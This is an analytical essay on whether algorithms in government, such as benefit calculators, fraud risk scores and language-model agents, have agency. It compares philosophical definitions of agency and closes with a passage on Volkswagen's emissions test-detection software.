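# Do Algorithms Have Agency? Built-in Purpose, Excluded Humans and Steered Decisions in Government

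## The claim and the public-sector settings it concerns

Governments use algorithms to calculate benefits, assess taxes, issue fines and pick cases for staff to check. An algorithm here is a procedure that a computer runs to turn data about a case into an output, such as a sum of money or a risk score. People may write its rules in advance, or a computer may learn a model from past cases. Some scholars of public administration, the field that studies how government offices work, hold that these algorithms have agency, a word that ordinarily applies to people and other beings that act.

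In *The agency of algorithms*, Rik Peeters (2020) wrote that "it can be assumed that algorithms have agency" and gave three grounds. Designers might give an algorithm a particular bias or purpose, such as profiling, which uses patterns in data about other people to sort people by predicted traits or risk. An algorithm might determine what people do, for instance by excluding them from a decision. It might also affect what officials decide, even when its design lets them check and overrule it. Here, "official" means anyone in a public body who decides a case or formally signs it off.

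Peeters assumes that algorithms have agency, without offering a general theory of what it takes to act. He borrows the idea from science and technology studies, a field that examines how technologies and societies shape each other. One source is Langdon Winner, who argued in 1980 that artefacts can have politics, either because somebody designed them to enforce a power relation or because the power comes with the technology itself. Another is actor-network theory, which Bruno Latour helped to found. In this theory, people and things are both actors in a network, and a thing has agency because people relate to it in a particular way. Objects also carry a "script" for action. For example, drivers stop at a red light and slow down for a speed bump. By analogy, a high risk score is a prompt to investigate.

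At the end of the article, Peeters defines the agency of algorithms as their power "to influence human behavior and decision-making beyond their computer code". This definition doesn't require goals, understanding or a mind, and apart from the mention of code, a speed bump would meet it. It also fits the three grounds unequally. It suits the case of an official who follows a score she could have ignored, but it fits less well when a system issues fines with nobody present, because there is no official whose decision the system could influence.

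Gerrits, in *Soul of a new machine*, also supports the claim and starts from the same actor-network theory, but argues that a machine-learning system gains agency if people act on its recommendations. Gerrits's examples include software that recommended which convicts might be eligible for parole, advice that the authorities usually followed, and a model of livestock disease that may recommend quarantining a region or destroying its animals. On this view, a risk score that every official ignored would have no agency, whatever its designers intended, whereas Peeters allows that designers can build agency in.

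### The evidence Peeters collected

Peeters reviewed existing publications and ran no experiment. In March 2020 he searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of academic publications, for five terms in titles and keywords, including "automated decision-making" and "digital discretion". (Discretion is an official's freedom to choose between lawful outcomes in a particular case.) He limited this search to journals of public administration and public policy, then followed citations backwards and forwards to find relevant work outside them. He kept books, research reports and peer-reviewed articles, in English or Dutch, that dealt with an algorithm in the public sector, mostly from the previous ten years. In the resulting 63 publications, he marked passages that referred to the agency of algorithms, whether it arose from technical and organisational design or from how people used the systems.

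The half of the review on design covers three variables: how far the office has automated the work, whether the algorithm decides or predicts, and whether it runs inside one organisation or across several. When agencies share data automatically, the office that decides a case usually depends on another agency's records and may know little about their origin or quality. The half on interaction covers why people who are allowed to overrule an algorithm often do not, for reasons ranging from limited attention to excessive trust, and why some front-line staff resist it.

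This method can trace how algorithms affect decisions, but it cannot show that "agency" is the right name for the effect, because the coding scheme assumed agency from the start. Peeters also concedes that there was little research on public administration itself, and he relies heavily on studies of policing and criminal justice. Not all later evidence shows people deferring to algorithms. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found that caseworkers were unlikely to change their decisions to match the scores.

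### Deciding and predicting

An automated administrative decision determines a person's rights or duties, such as whether a parent receives child benefit. A prediction estimates something about a person, often a risk, but does not by itself determine their rights or duties. Peeters finds automated decisions mostly in routine work, and predictions more often in work such as child protection or sentencing, where an official is supposed to weigh the case.

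Routine decisions are well suited to rules that people write in advance. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, explain that a law with an if/then structure translates easily into a decision tree, unlike a law that only lists the interests an official must weigh. Dutch speeding law has an if/then structure, so a driver 15 kilometres an hour over the limit owes a fixed fine, whatever the circumstances.

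Nobody can write down a comparable rule for spotting a fraudulent claim, so a predictive model learns from past cases which combinations of features went with fraud, and scores new claims by their resemblance to those cases. Peeters notes that even the most autonomous learning system has an objective function, a formula that people design to set what the system searches for.

Whether an algorithm's rules are hand-written or learned from data does not determine whether an office uses its output as a prediction or a decision. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) report in *Automated Discretion* that the Dutch tax authority used a pre-defined set of fraud risk rules to pick out returns for manual checking. Hand-written rules can therefore sort people by risk, and an office could equally connect a learned model directly to the payment system.

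### From the street to the system

The political scientist Michael Lipsky coined the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees who deal with citizens face to face and have substantial discretion over what those citizens get. The officials who once awarded Dutch student grants are an example. According to Bovens and Zouridis, they sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could afford an education.

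Computers entered this office in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. By the early 1980s the computer proposed the award and the official accepted or rejected it. The official was still formally responsible, but in practice just pressed a button. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the students' forms and the computer decided. A person looked at the application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. When they wrote, the grants agency was approaching the next stage, a system-level bureaucracy, in which applicants enter their own data and the remaining staff build and maintain the systems, run the organisation, or handle questions and complaints.

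Traffic fines changed in the same way, but faster. From 1990, cameras photographed speeding cars and a central agency's computers issued the fines without human intervention. Previously, a driver who could prove that a traffic sign had been missing might get the fine reduced. The new law ruled this out, and the agency had no way to grant such a reduction.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moved to the system designers rather than disappearing. Designers had to choose definitions, settle vague terms and decide how to link one system to another. For instance, whoever programmed the student grants system in effect made policy by choosing one reading of the rules on travel expenses. The administrative court rejected that reading, which meant the system had applied the law wrongly to every student it covered.

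In their update, Zouridis and colleagues report that a computer made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and about 90% of the decisions on 11 million tax returns a year. The rest went to officials, partly because the software had flagged those cases as possible fraud. So even where people still decide, an algorithm may have determined which cases reach them.

Zouridis and colleagues limit their argument to large agencies that process cases in bulk, and make no claims about police, courts or social work. Much of Peeters's evidence on how people respond to algorithms comes from those settings. The best material on excluding humans therefore covers different kinds of office from the best material on influencing them, and a finding from a courtroom may not apply to a tax department.

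### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automation often describe the human's position in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a machine takes in information and something happens as a result. Peeters uses a scheme from the debate about military robots, an early version of which appeared in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012). The philosopher Danaher applied the scheme to a tax office in *The Threat of Algocracy*, and Peeters adapted that example.

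| Position of the human | Weapons (Human Rights Watch) | Tax office (Danaher) | Tax office (Peeters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The robot selects targets and uses force only on a human command | The algorithm selects people to audit, but only when an official asks | The algorithm merely selects people to audit |
| On the loop | The robot selects targets and uses force while an operator watches and can override it | The system runs constantly and issues recommendations, warrants or summonses, which officials choose whether to carry out | The algorithm selects people and suggests enforcement measures, which officials choose whether to follow |
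| Out of the loop | The robot selects targets and uses force with no human input | The machine does everything | The algorithm selects people and measures with no human intervention |

The middle row covers two different situations. An operator who does nothing lets the weapon fire, whereas a tax official who does nothing leaves the summons undelivered. Overriding therefore means stopping something already under way in the weapons case, while for the official it means departing from the algorithm's recommendation by declining to start something. Peeters is not quite consistent on this, since his summary table says that humans in the middle position can override a "default intervention", which is closer to the weapons version. Any claim that a human is "on the loop" therefore needs to specify what happens if that human does nothing.

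The labels also give little information about the quality of the supervision. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous if the human on the loop can supervise it only in a very limited way. For similar reasons, Peeters treats the absence of humans as a matter of degree.

### An invented benefits office

To help distinguish the arguments, suppose a city benefits office receives 10,000 claims for income support each month. A software firm has trained a model on the office's past fraud investigations, and the model gives every claim a score from 0 to 100. The head of the office has set thresholds at 70 and 90. The 9,600 claims that score below 70 go straight to payment. The 360 that score from 70 to 90 appear on an official's screen with the score and a recommendation to suspend payment. The official may pay anyway, but has to write down a reason. The software immediately suspends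 payment on the 40 that score above 90, and an official looks at the claim only if the claimant complains.

One claimant is a cleaner whose hours change from week to week. Irregular earnings were common in the fraud cases the model learned from, and her claim scores 82 even though nothing else about it is suspicious.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a real model for a similar job. It assesses requests for advances, which new claimants of Universal Credit, a state benefit, can ask for before their first regular payment. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, reports that the model, in use since around 2022, gives claimants a risk score and flags those above a threshold for staff to review. But the review differs from the one in the invented office. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, the employee who reviews a request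 sees no risk rating and isn't told that the model referred it. The department also mixes in requests from a control group. It reports that the model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection, and that legitimate requests flagged by the model are paid a median of one day later than those approved automatically.

How a department describes such a system depends on which step it is describing. DWP stated in an October 2026 answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That is compatible with the advances model, which sends requests to a reviewer, not an investigator. A month later, the department was testing a model to pick existing claims for review, again with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select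 Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

### Three arguments

Peeters presents his grounds together as ways that algorithms have agency. They work better as three separate arguments. Each has its own weak point and may support a different kind of agency.

According to the argument from built-in purpose, anything that works towards an end in case after case is acting. The firm made the scoring software to find likely fraud, and the software sorts every claim to that end, so it acts. If the argument succeeds, it supports agency in the fairly rich sense of pursuing goals. But it is doubtful that the goal is the software's own, since the firm and the head of the office had it first.

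A different argument rests on exclusion, a design in which no human can change the outcome before it takes effect. Forty claimants a month lose their payments before any official has seen their files. The argument is that someone or something decided each case, and since no official did, the software did. This might establish that the software can operate without a human prompt, which requires no goals. An opponent will reply that the head of the office decided all forty cases in advance by choosing the number 90.

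The argument from steering concerns the cleaner. Steering means changing what officials decide while leaving them formally free to decide otherwise. Suppose the official suspends her payment because the screen shows a score of 82, but would have paid her if it had shown no score. The software has then made a difference to the decision, which is enough for agency on Peeters's definition. This is a modest kind of agency that a misleading paper form could also have. Unlike the other two arguments, this one also depends on how often officials would have decided differently without the score, which has to be measured.

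Someone can accept one of these arguments without accepting the others. DWP built its advances model to find fraud, so the argument from purpose fully applies to it, but the staff who decide the flagged requests never see a score that could steer them.

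## What makes something an agent

The arguments from built-in purpose, exclusion and steering are all meant to show that algorithms have agency, but they rely on different senses of the word. Broadly, an agent is anything that can act. Philosophers, sociologists and computer scientists disagree about what acting requires, and their answers fall roughly into four kinds, from weakest to strongest.

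Something has causal agency if it makes a difference to what happens. It has functional agency if its behaviour meets certain criteria, such as responding to its surroundings, acting without a prompt and adapting. Neither requires a mind. Something has intentional agency if it pursues goals based on states that work as beliefs and desires. A moral agent is something that others can rightly hold responsible for what it does.

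### Making a difference

In *Reassembling the Social*, Latour counts a thing as an actor if it makes a difference to what some other agent does. By this test, a speed bump is an actor, because drivers would go faster without it.

The idea of a script helps explain how an inert object can do this. Latour and the sociologist Madeleine Akrich developed the idea in the early 1990s, using the word for the assumptions designers build into an object about who will use it and what those people will do. The engineer who orders a speed bump wants drivers to slow down near a school, and uses the bump to do a job that a police officer could have done. The driver may not care about the children, but she slows down to spare her car. Users can also refuse the script, such as by swerving around the bump. In the invented benefits office, an official who pays a flagged claim has to write down a reason, and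 one who suspends it doesn't. This difference is also part of the software's script, and it gives a busy official a motive for suspending payment that has nothing to do with fraud.

Latour's lecture *How Better to Register the Agency of Things* adds a distinction between performance and competence. When people in a laboratory watch an unfamiliar material absorb water, they record a performance but can't yet say what the material is. Once they know it as "hydrophilic cotton", absorbing water becomes a competence, an attribute they can use to predict what the material will do. Causal agency requires only performance, so an observer can record that a risk score changed a decision without any theory of what a risk score is.

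An obvious objection is that nearly everything now counts as an agent. Van Lier raises it in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023) against a broad definition at the start of *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), by the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders. That definition counts any system as an agent if it starts a change in its environment or exerts power on it. Floridi and Sanders accept that this does not distinguish a man called Jan from an earthquake. Van Lier replies that "cause" or "force" would then serve as well as "agent", and that any useful distinction has to come from an added adjective, as in "rational agent" or "moral agent". She would keep "agent" on its own for entities that things can be "up to".

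Latour's supporters can answer that the breadth is deliberate. The test identifies what belongs in an explanation of events, and a sociologist who left out the speed bump would explain the traffic badly. This is a fair defence of the method, but under this definition "algorithms have agency" means only that algorithms influence what people do, which few critics would deny.

### Responding, starting and adapting

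Floridi and Sanders also have a narrower definition, with three criteria. A system has a state, which is whatever an observer would record about it at a given moment, and rules by which one state leads to the next. It is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing state, autonomous if it can change state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change its rules. A system can meet all three criteria without free will, feelings or understanding.

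Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, illustrates the criteria with a self-driving car. The driver enters a destination, and the software plans a route. When news of an obstacle arrives, the software picks another route without telling the driver. It has responded to its surroundings, changed the route without being ordered to, and adjusted its behaviour to the task. Here "autonomous" means free of direct human control. This is a looser condition than changing state without any stimulus, since the news of the obstacle was a stimulus. The difference matters in a benefits office, where a lot of software runs unattended overnight but does nothing until data arrive.

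Floridi and Sanders add that whether something is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features that an observer chooses to describe. Suppose the firm behind the fraud score retrains the model every January on the past year's investigations. An official who watches the system over several years sees the rules change and may call it adaptable. An engineer who looks at the model in June finds fixed numbers that turn every claim into a score in the same way. If the engineer's description includes the staff who start the retraining, then the staff are the ones who change the rules.

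*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* turns this point into a criticism. It distinguishes the user's view of a system from the designer's, and considers software controlled by a table of instructions that the software cannot modify. To a user, such a system might seem to be an agent much like a person. On the designer's view, the fixed table is visible and the designer is fully responsible for what the system does. Anyone who argues that an algorithm is an agent therefore has to justify choosing one view over the other. In government that choice is rarely neutral, because claimants and officials usually have only the user's view.

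Floridi has since applied the idea to large language models, which produce text by predicting what comes next. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he argues that such systems can act successfully without needing to understand. He contrasts them with a sea wave, which has effects but can't learn to produce different or better ones. This partly answers van Lier, since requiring an agent to learn would exclude the earthquake as well, though it would also exclude a good deal of government software.

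### The octopus's tentacle

Figà-Talamanca argues that something can meet the three criteria without being an agent, and gives the octopus's tentacle as an example. About three fifths of an octopus's nervous system lies in its tentacles. Each tentacle can tell food from other objects by touch and chemistry, and can react without instructions from the brain. A severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. In experiments on how octopuses fetch food, the tentacle's own nerves, not the brain, determined where it bent. The tentacle also seems to store patterns of movement acquired through experience. It is therefore interactive, autonomous and adaptable, but it seems wrong to call it an agent.

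Figà-Talamanca's explanation is that a tentacle lacks "functional unity", which means both generating goals and pursuing them. The tentacle pursues goals without generating them, while the octopus's brain, on its own, arguably generates goals without pursuing them. When an attached tentacle carries food to the mouth, an observer can call the movement fetching. If a severed tentacle made exactly the same movement, with the same nerve activity, it might be fetching, inspecting or just twitching, and nothing in the tentacle would determine which. Its behaviour has a purpose only in relation to the whole animal. In the same way, he argues, route-planning software is only "driving" because a person wanted to go somewhere.

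A defender of functional agency might say that artificial agents are a special kind of agent and need not resemble animals. Figà-Talamanca answers that if they differ from other agents in all the ways that usually matter, they deserve a new name. He suggests "responsive and contested scaffolds", meaning parts of our surroundings that we use to get things done, that react to us, and whose actions are hard to assign to an owner.

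A harder objection is that a sailor's work also makes full sense only as part of sailing the ship, yet nobody concludes that sailors aren't agents. Figà-Talamanca replies that we can describe each sailor's steering or calculating as intentional even when we look at it alone, which we can't do with a compass. This reply works well for compasses and risk scores, but less well for a language-model system that has to correct a claimant's address, searches the file, finds two versions and checks the dates to see which is newer. An observer could describe those steps as purposeful without knowing who gave the instruction.

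Floridi and Sanders's theory also allows the tentacle to be an agent at one level of description and part of an agent at another, though this moves the theory further from ordinary usage. The octopus shows that meeting the three criteria doesn't settle whose purposes the behaviour serves, and the argument from built-in purpose depends on whose purposes those are. It doesn't refute the criteria as a stipulated definition.

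### Norms of its own

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) reviewed definitions from robotics and biology and found a common core, in which a system does something by itself, in an environment, according to some goal or norm. It drew three conditions for agency from this. The first is individuality, meaning that the system marks itself off from its surroundings without relying on an observer to draw the boundary. A cell does this by building its own membrane, whereas a desk, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them.

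The second condition, interactional asymmetry, is that the system is the active source of what happens between it and its environment. This is hard to define by energy, because a gliding bird acts although the wind does most of the work. It is also hard to define by statistics, because for most of the way down a diver and a person who fell off the cliff move almost identically. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore use a small model. Let S be the state of the system and E the state of its environment. Each changes in a way that depends on both, under a set of background conditions Q:

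dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E)

So far the two sides are on equal terms. The asymmetry comes from a third equation, which holds only for some stretch of time:

Δp = H(S)

Here p stands for the conditions within Q that the system can alter. The diver's muscles change p by replacing solid ground with free fall, and the laws of physics determine what follows. The person who fell made no such change. An agent is a system that repeatedly changes p, though not necessarily all the time.

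The remaining condition, normativity, requires the system to regulate its interactions according to a norm that it generates or has made its own, so that it can fail by its own standard. A planet can't fail to obey the laws of physics. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but they follow no norm of hers, so they are not actions. A kitten warmed by its mother benefits by its own norm, but the mother does the warming. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions because it produces itself, moves itself, and dies if it swims the wrong way for long enough.

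The definition doesn't require biology, since any self-sustaining organisation of the right kind would do. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) conclude that current software still falls short. They argue that a language model depends on people and machines to maintain it, and that it is unclear whether the individual would be the text passing through, the mathematical operations or the hardware. Its training goal comes from outside, and nothing is at stake for it. They think some systems come closer to meeting the asymmetry condition. A bare model only reacts to a prompt, but a system that stores memories, makes plans, uses tools and feeds its own output back in can partly shape what it does next. They classify language models as automata, which can carry out complicated operations without supervision but cannot set their own norms.

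Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same material. They combine the two functional definitions into four conditions (interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and normativity) and find that systems built on large models meet all four more fully than other kinds of AI. The disagreement is mostly about what normativity means. Wissuchek and Zschech take it to mean that specific goals guide the behaviour, and they allow people to set those goals at the start, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a goal imposed by somebody else fails the condition. Anyone who cites "minimal agency" to argue that algorithms have agency should state which version they mean.

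### Beliefs, desires and reasons

Philosophers have mostly started from the case of a person who does something for a reason. On the standard theory of action, associated with Donald Davidson, an event is an action if the agent's beliefs and desires cause it in the right way and give the reason for it. For example, an official might suspend a payment because she wants to prevent fraud and believes that the claim is false. If she stops the same payment by hitting the wrong key, she has not intentionally suspended it. Pacherie (2026) notes in *Agency* that this starting point makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency.

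It is also unclear how to tell whether a machine has beliefs. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed asking whether we can predict its behaviour by taking the "intentional stance", which means assuming that it has beliefs and desires and will do what makes sense given them. People predict chess programs this way, expecting them to protect their queens, because working through the code would take far too long. For Dennett, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way counts as an intentional system, however it works inside.

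Many people think this makes agency too easy to attribute, because it then seems to depend on the observer. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, keeps the method but treats a successful intentional explanation as evidence of agency rather than as agency itself, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. Similarly, physicists have reason to think gravity is real because it explains so much. List defines a belief as a state that represents how the world is, and a desire as a state that represents a goal or ranks possible outcomes. On these definitions, he finds good reasons to view many AI systems as intentional agents. He does not try to settle whether any current system has free will, which on his account also requires a choice between alternatives and control over the resulting action.

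List answers the objection that such a system is only an algorithm by arguing that one thing can have several correct descriptions. A person is a mass of cells exchanging chemical signals, but it can still be true that she went to work because she had promised to. List looks for the description that best explains the behaviour. To test this, he treats a mental state as the cause of an action if the agent would not have acted without that state, and would still have acted with it in other similar circumstances. He proposes that an AI system controls its actions if its representations and goals sometimes explain them better than the low-level states of its algorithm do.

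The fraud score does badly on this test. Suppose an official predicts its output by assuming that it wants to find fraud and knows what is in the file. The cleaner's file contains nothing suspicious except irregular hours, so the official should expect a low score, but the actual score is 82. The official can account for this by adding that the software "believes" irregular earnings are a sign of fraud, but that only restates a statistical weight in psychological language and makes no new predictions.

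Language models are a more open case. Their answers can vary with the wording of a question, which suggests that the answers don't reflect stable beliefs, and some critics call the models "stochastic parrots" that produce statistically likely text. Against this, List cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that accurate internal representations might be very useful for predicting text, so training could produce them as a by-product. He also cites experiments by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units inside language models that reliably encoded places and dates. Because this evidence is about the system's internal workings, it offers a reason to attribute beliefs to the system beyond the convenience of talking that way.

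Describing a system as an agent can be useful without showing that it really is one. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, point out that companies have a commercial interest in products that seem like people, and that people relying on untrained common sense will often be fooled. An impression of agency is weak evidence when a product has been designed to create it. List's conditions are stricter because they require behaviour to vary systematically with the supposed belief or goal, which researchers can check. Even so, such evidence could at most show that a system has states that play the role of beliefs and desires. Whether that is enough for "real" belief is an old, unresolved dispute in the philosophy of mind.

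### Being responsible

A dog has beliefs and desires, but we don't hold it morally responsible for what it does, because moral agency requires more than goals. A moral agent is usually also expected to have some control over what it does, including the ability to do otherwise, and to understand the moral reasons for and against it. Courts already make similar distinctions. As List notes, a judge treats a premeditated crime differently from harm done by a sleepwalker.

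The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in *Moral Zombies* (2021) that algorithms cannot meet the extra conditions, because they feel nothing. She compares them to the zombies of philosophical thought experiments, which behave just like people but have no experience. She argues that one has to know what pain is like to understand what it means to hurt someone. For an algorithm, values could only be items on a list, perhaps ranked by weight. A being that feels nothing can't value anything, so it can't act for moral reasons or be accountable for what it does.

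Véliz's argument is strongest for systems like the benefits calculator, which contains no representation of the claimant's hardship. It depends on two disputed premises. The first is that no algorithm is sentient. Hardly anyone doubts this of a risk score, but it is harder to prove for every future system. The second is that moral understanding requires feeling. A critic could point out that a person who had never felt physical pain might still learn what it does to others and take it seriously. Véliz can answer that such a person would have felt other things, such as grief or fear, and that a machine without feeling has nothing from which to develop moral understanding.

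Floridi and Sanders reject the whole approach. They propose a "mind-less morality" in which an observer sets a threshold on what a system does. The agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. But they separate moral agency from responsibility, so their moral agents need not be responsible for anything. They therefore disagree with Véliz less than the shared term "moral agent" suggests. Brey (2014) avoids the term by calling artefacts "moral factors", things that affect what is right or wrong in a situation without being moral agents. That description seems adequate for a fraud score that wrongly stops a cleaner's income, and it doesn't encourage the idea that nobody else is to blame.

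A different argument against machine agency concerns norms and does not depend on consciousness. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, considers language models trained on human feedback. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns from the rankings to give each answer a single score, and training then pushes the first model towards answers that score highly. Sarma argues that this puts accuracy, politeness and safety on one scale, so enough of one can make up for a lack of another. On this view, a genuine agent must be able to treat some limits as non-negotiable and stop when it is about to cross one. Systems that only optimise can imitate this without doing it. Sarma compares them to a courtroom recording, which can contain the same true statement as a witness's testimony, although only the witness is obliged to be truthful.

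Inferring how a model works from how it was trained is open to question. A trained model does not calculate its reward each time it answers, and the training method alone does not determine which mechanisms the model ends up with. Natural selection also favours a single quantity, reproductive success, and it produced people who keep promises even when doing so is against their own interests. Sarma accepts that human agents also optimise, but holds that they work in other ways too, whereas these AI systems only optimise. This claim about the internal workings of trained models needs evidence from studying them.

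Sarma's autopilot example is also weaker than it looks, because real autopilots can disconnect when their instruments contradict each other. In her example, the autopilot carries on smoothly, while a human pilot would recognise that something is wrong. But the autopilot on Air France flight 447 disconnected in 2009, when ice caused inconsistent airspeed readings. Sarma could reply that it was following a rule engineers wrote, and that norms, unlike rules, cover situations nobody anticipated. This is reasonable, but it changes the test from whether a system can stop to whether it understands why it should.

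### Agency by degrees

Each definition so far has drawn a line between agents and everything else. Symons and Abumusab think insisting on such a line gets in the way of ethical questions about technology, because a system may have some aspects of agency and lack others. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung develops this idea by dividing agency into five dimensions.

Goal-directedness is the basic dimension. A system is minimally goal-directed if it aims for certain states in many situations and maintains them against disturbance, so that describing its goals helps predict its behavior. Autonomy is the ability to start acting without an outside prompt and, at higher levels, to learn instead of relying on built-in knowledge. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without going through someone else. Planning involves decisions that depend on one another over time, and requires a learned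 sensitivity to steps that are useful only because of what they lead to. Intentionality, the fifth dimension, is acting for reasons. Dung proposes that a system has it if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or reject them.

A system that isn't at least minimally goal-directed scores zero on every dimension of agency and is not an agent. Dung gives the example of a pocket calculator, which produces correct sums but has no state that it keeps seeking out or maintaining, so it isn't useful to describe it as having goals. A chess program scores higher, because it helps an opponent to think of the program as trying to take the queen.

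Efficacy corresponds closely to whether a human is in the loop. Dung holds that a system lacks even minimal efficacy if it merely presents information on which a person then acts. In the invented office, the model gives the cleaner's claim a score of 82 and an official decides. If the head of the office lowered the upper threshold from 90 to 80, the same score would stop her payment at once, even though the model and its calculation had not changed. If the model counts as goal-directed at all, changing one line in the settings can raise or lower its agency. Efficacy therefore belongs to the whole arrangement of software, thresholds and staff, and a reviewer who examined only the model would miss it.

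Because the dimensions are separate, one system can rank higher than another on planning but lower on efficacy, and there may be no answer to which has more agency overall. Assessing each dimension separately is more informative than a yes-or-no answer, but less useful to a court or legislature, which eventually has to decide whether a rule applies.

### Five cases

Five examples show how far the definitions diverge. The first is an ordinary asphalt speed bump. The second is a simple thermostat that switches the heating on when a room falls below 19 degrees and off when it rises above 21. The third is a benefits calculator that applies fixed rules to a claimant's income, rent and number of children to work out the award. The fourth is the fraud score from the invented office. The fifth is a language-model agent of the kind in use in 2026. When a member of staff asks it to clear a backlog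 of changes of address, it makes a plan, searches the files, updates the records through other software, checks the results and revises its plan when something fails.

| Definition | Speed bump | Thermostat | Benefits calculator | Fraud score | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latour's test (causal) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone acts on it | Yes |
| Criteria of Floridi and Sanders (functional) | No | No: interactive only | No: its rules never adapt | Only if the description includes retraining | Yes, on the user's view |
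| Conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues (functional) | No | No | No | No | No, but partly the source of its actions |
| Dennett's stance, as List uses it (intentional) | No | Barely: one fixed goal | No | Doubtful | Plausibly |
| Véliz's conditions (moral) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Dung's dimensions | None | Minimal goal-directedness | None | Doubtful | Most, with acting for reasons unsettled |

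The thermostat passes Latour's test because people in a heated room don't get up to light a fire. It also holds the temperature steady when someone opens a window. The benefits calculator, which is close to Dung's pocket calculator, doesn't hold anything steady. It works out an award when data arrive, and a clerk who knows the rules can predict the award perfectly without mentioning goals.

The fraud score is the hardest to classify. Like the pocket calculator, it returns a number without pursuing any state of affairs. Someone could still argue that the best way to predict its behavior is to attribute to it the goal of predicting fraud accurately, since Dung accepts the equivalent claim about sophisticated language models and text prediction. Wissuchek and Zschech grant models of this type some interactivity and limited autonomy, but note that they can't change their own objectives.

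The definitions conflict most over the language-model agent. A plain chatbot scores poorly on two of Dung's dimensions because it waits for a prompt and produces only text. Tools remove the second limit, and a long task loosens the first because the system chooses many steps itself after the initial instruction. It also changes its approach when a step fails. To the member of staff, this looks like adaptation, although an engineer may find that the model's underlying numbers stayed the same throughout. The system may also qualify as an intentional agent while failing the conditions for minimal agency that a bacterium meets. The four kinds therefore don't form a strict hierarchy, since a machine can have the features that definitions based on reasoning pick out without having those picked out by definitions based on living things.

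Most of the government systems in the debate resemble the third and fourth columns rather than the fifth. A system's degree of agency is a poor guide to how much power it gives an office over people. By several definitions, the benefits calculator has less agency than the thermostat, yet it determines the income of thousands of households.

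## When a purpose or a bias is built into the algorithm

The argument from built-in purpose has three premises:

1. The algorithm serves a goal.
2. That goal explains what the algorithm does.
3. If a thing's goal explains what it does, the thing is an agent.

It follows that the algorithm is an agent. In the invented benefits office, the scoring software serves the goal of finding fraud, and this goal seems to explain why some claims score higher than others.

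"A thing's goal" can mean either the goal somebody made it for or a goal it pursues itself. A corkscrew has a spiral and a handle because somebody made it to open bottles. If a maker's goal were enough for agency, every corkscrew would be an agent. If the thing has to pursue the goal itself, the third premise is much more plausible, since it comes close to the definition of intentional agency. But then the first premise needs evidence, and the software firm's desire to find fraud doesn't provide it.

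A defender of the argument could look for an algorithm that fits its goal so closely that the difference between the two hardly matters. Volkswagen's emissions software is a good candidate. Although no government ran it, Volkswagen used it to deceive government regulators for years, and court records document its purpose unusually well.

### Software that recognised a test

In 2006, Volkswagen engineers began to design a diesel engine for the United States, which was tightening its limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of polluting gases. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, those involved realised that they could not build an engine that both met the limits and attracted enough buyers, so they decided to cheat on the emissions test. In January 2017, the company agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges.

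In the official emissions test, a car drives on a set of rollers, called a dynamometer, and follows a published sequence of speeds, called a drive cycle. Volkswagen's software checked whether the car's driving matched one of these cycles. If it did, the engine ran in a mode that met the limits. Otherwise, the software cut back the emissions controls, and the car gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States.

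People naturally say that the software cleaned up the exhaust to pass the test. Anyone who knew that purpose could predict what the car would do on the test rollers without reading any code, so the second premise seems well supported.

However, the explanation fails in an actual case. In March 2014, West Virginia University published a study that found large differences between some of these cars' emissions on the road and on the dynamometer. The road measurements were as dangerous to Volkswagen as any official test, but the software left the emissions controls cut back because the driving didn't match a published test cycle. The software checked for a pattern and contained nothing that represented being caught. Volkswagen's employees did the concealing. For more than 18 months, the Department of Justice says, they gave regulators data and explanations that made the gap look like an innocent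 technical problem.

The way the software improved also counts against the argument. Around 2012, parts began to fail in some of the cars, and the engineers suspected that the test mode was putting too much stress on the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that the car started in road mode and switched only when it detected a test. They also made it check the steering wheel's angle, which helped it detect when the car was on the rollers. The engineers noticed the fault, worked out a likely cause and found a better way to cheat, while the software ran unchanged until they intervened.

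An agent can be ignorant and still have a goal. A burglar who walks past a hidden camera is still trying not to be seen, and one sign of this is that he would avoid the camera if an accomplice pointed it out. Volkswagen's software, however, would have kept comparing the driving with the published test cycles even if it had been given information about the researchers' equipment. The goal of avoiding detection explains why the engineers wrote it that way.

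### Users, designers and artefacts

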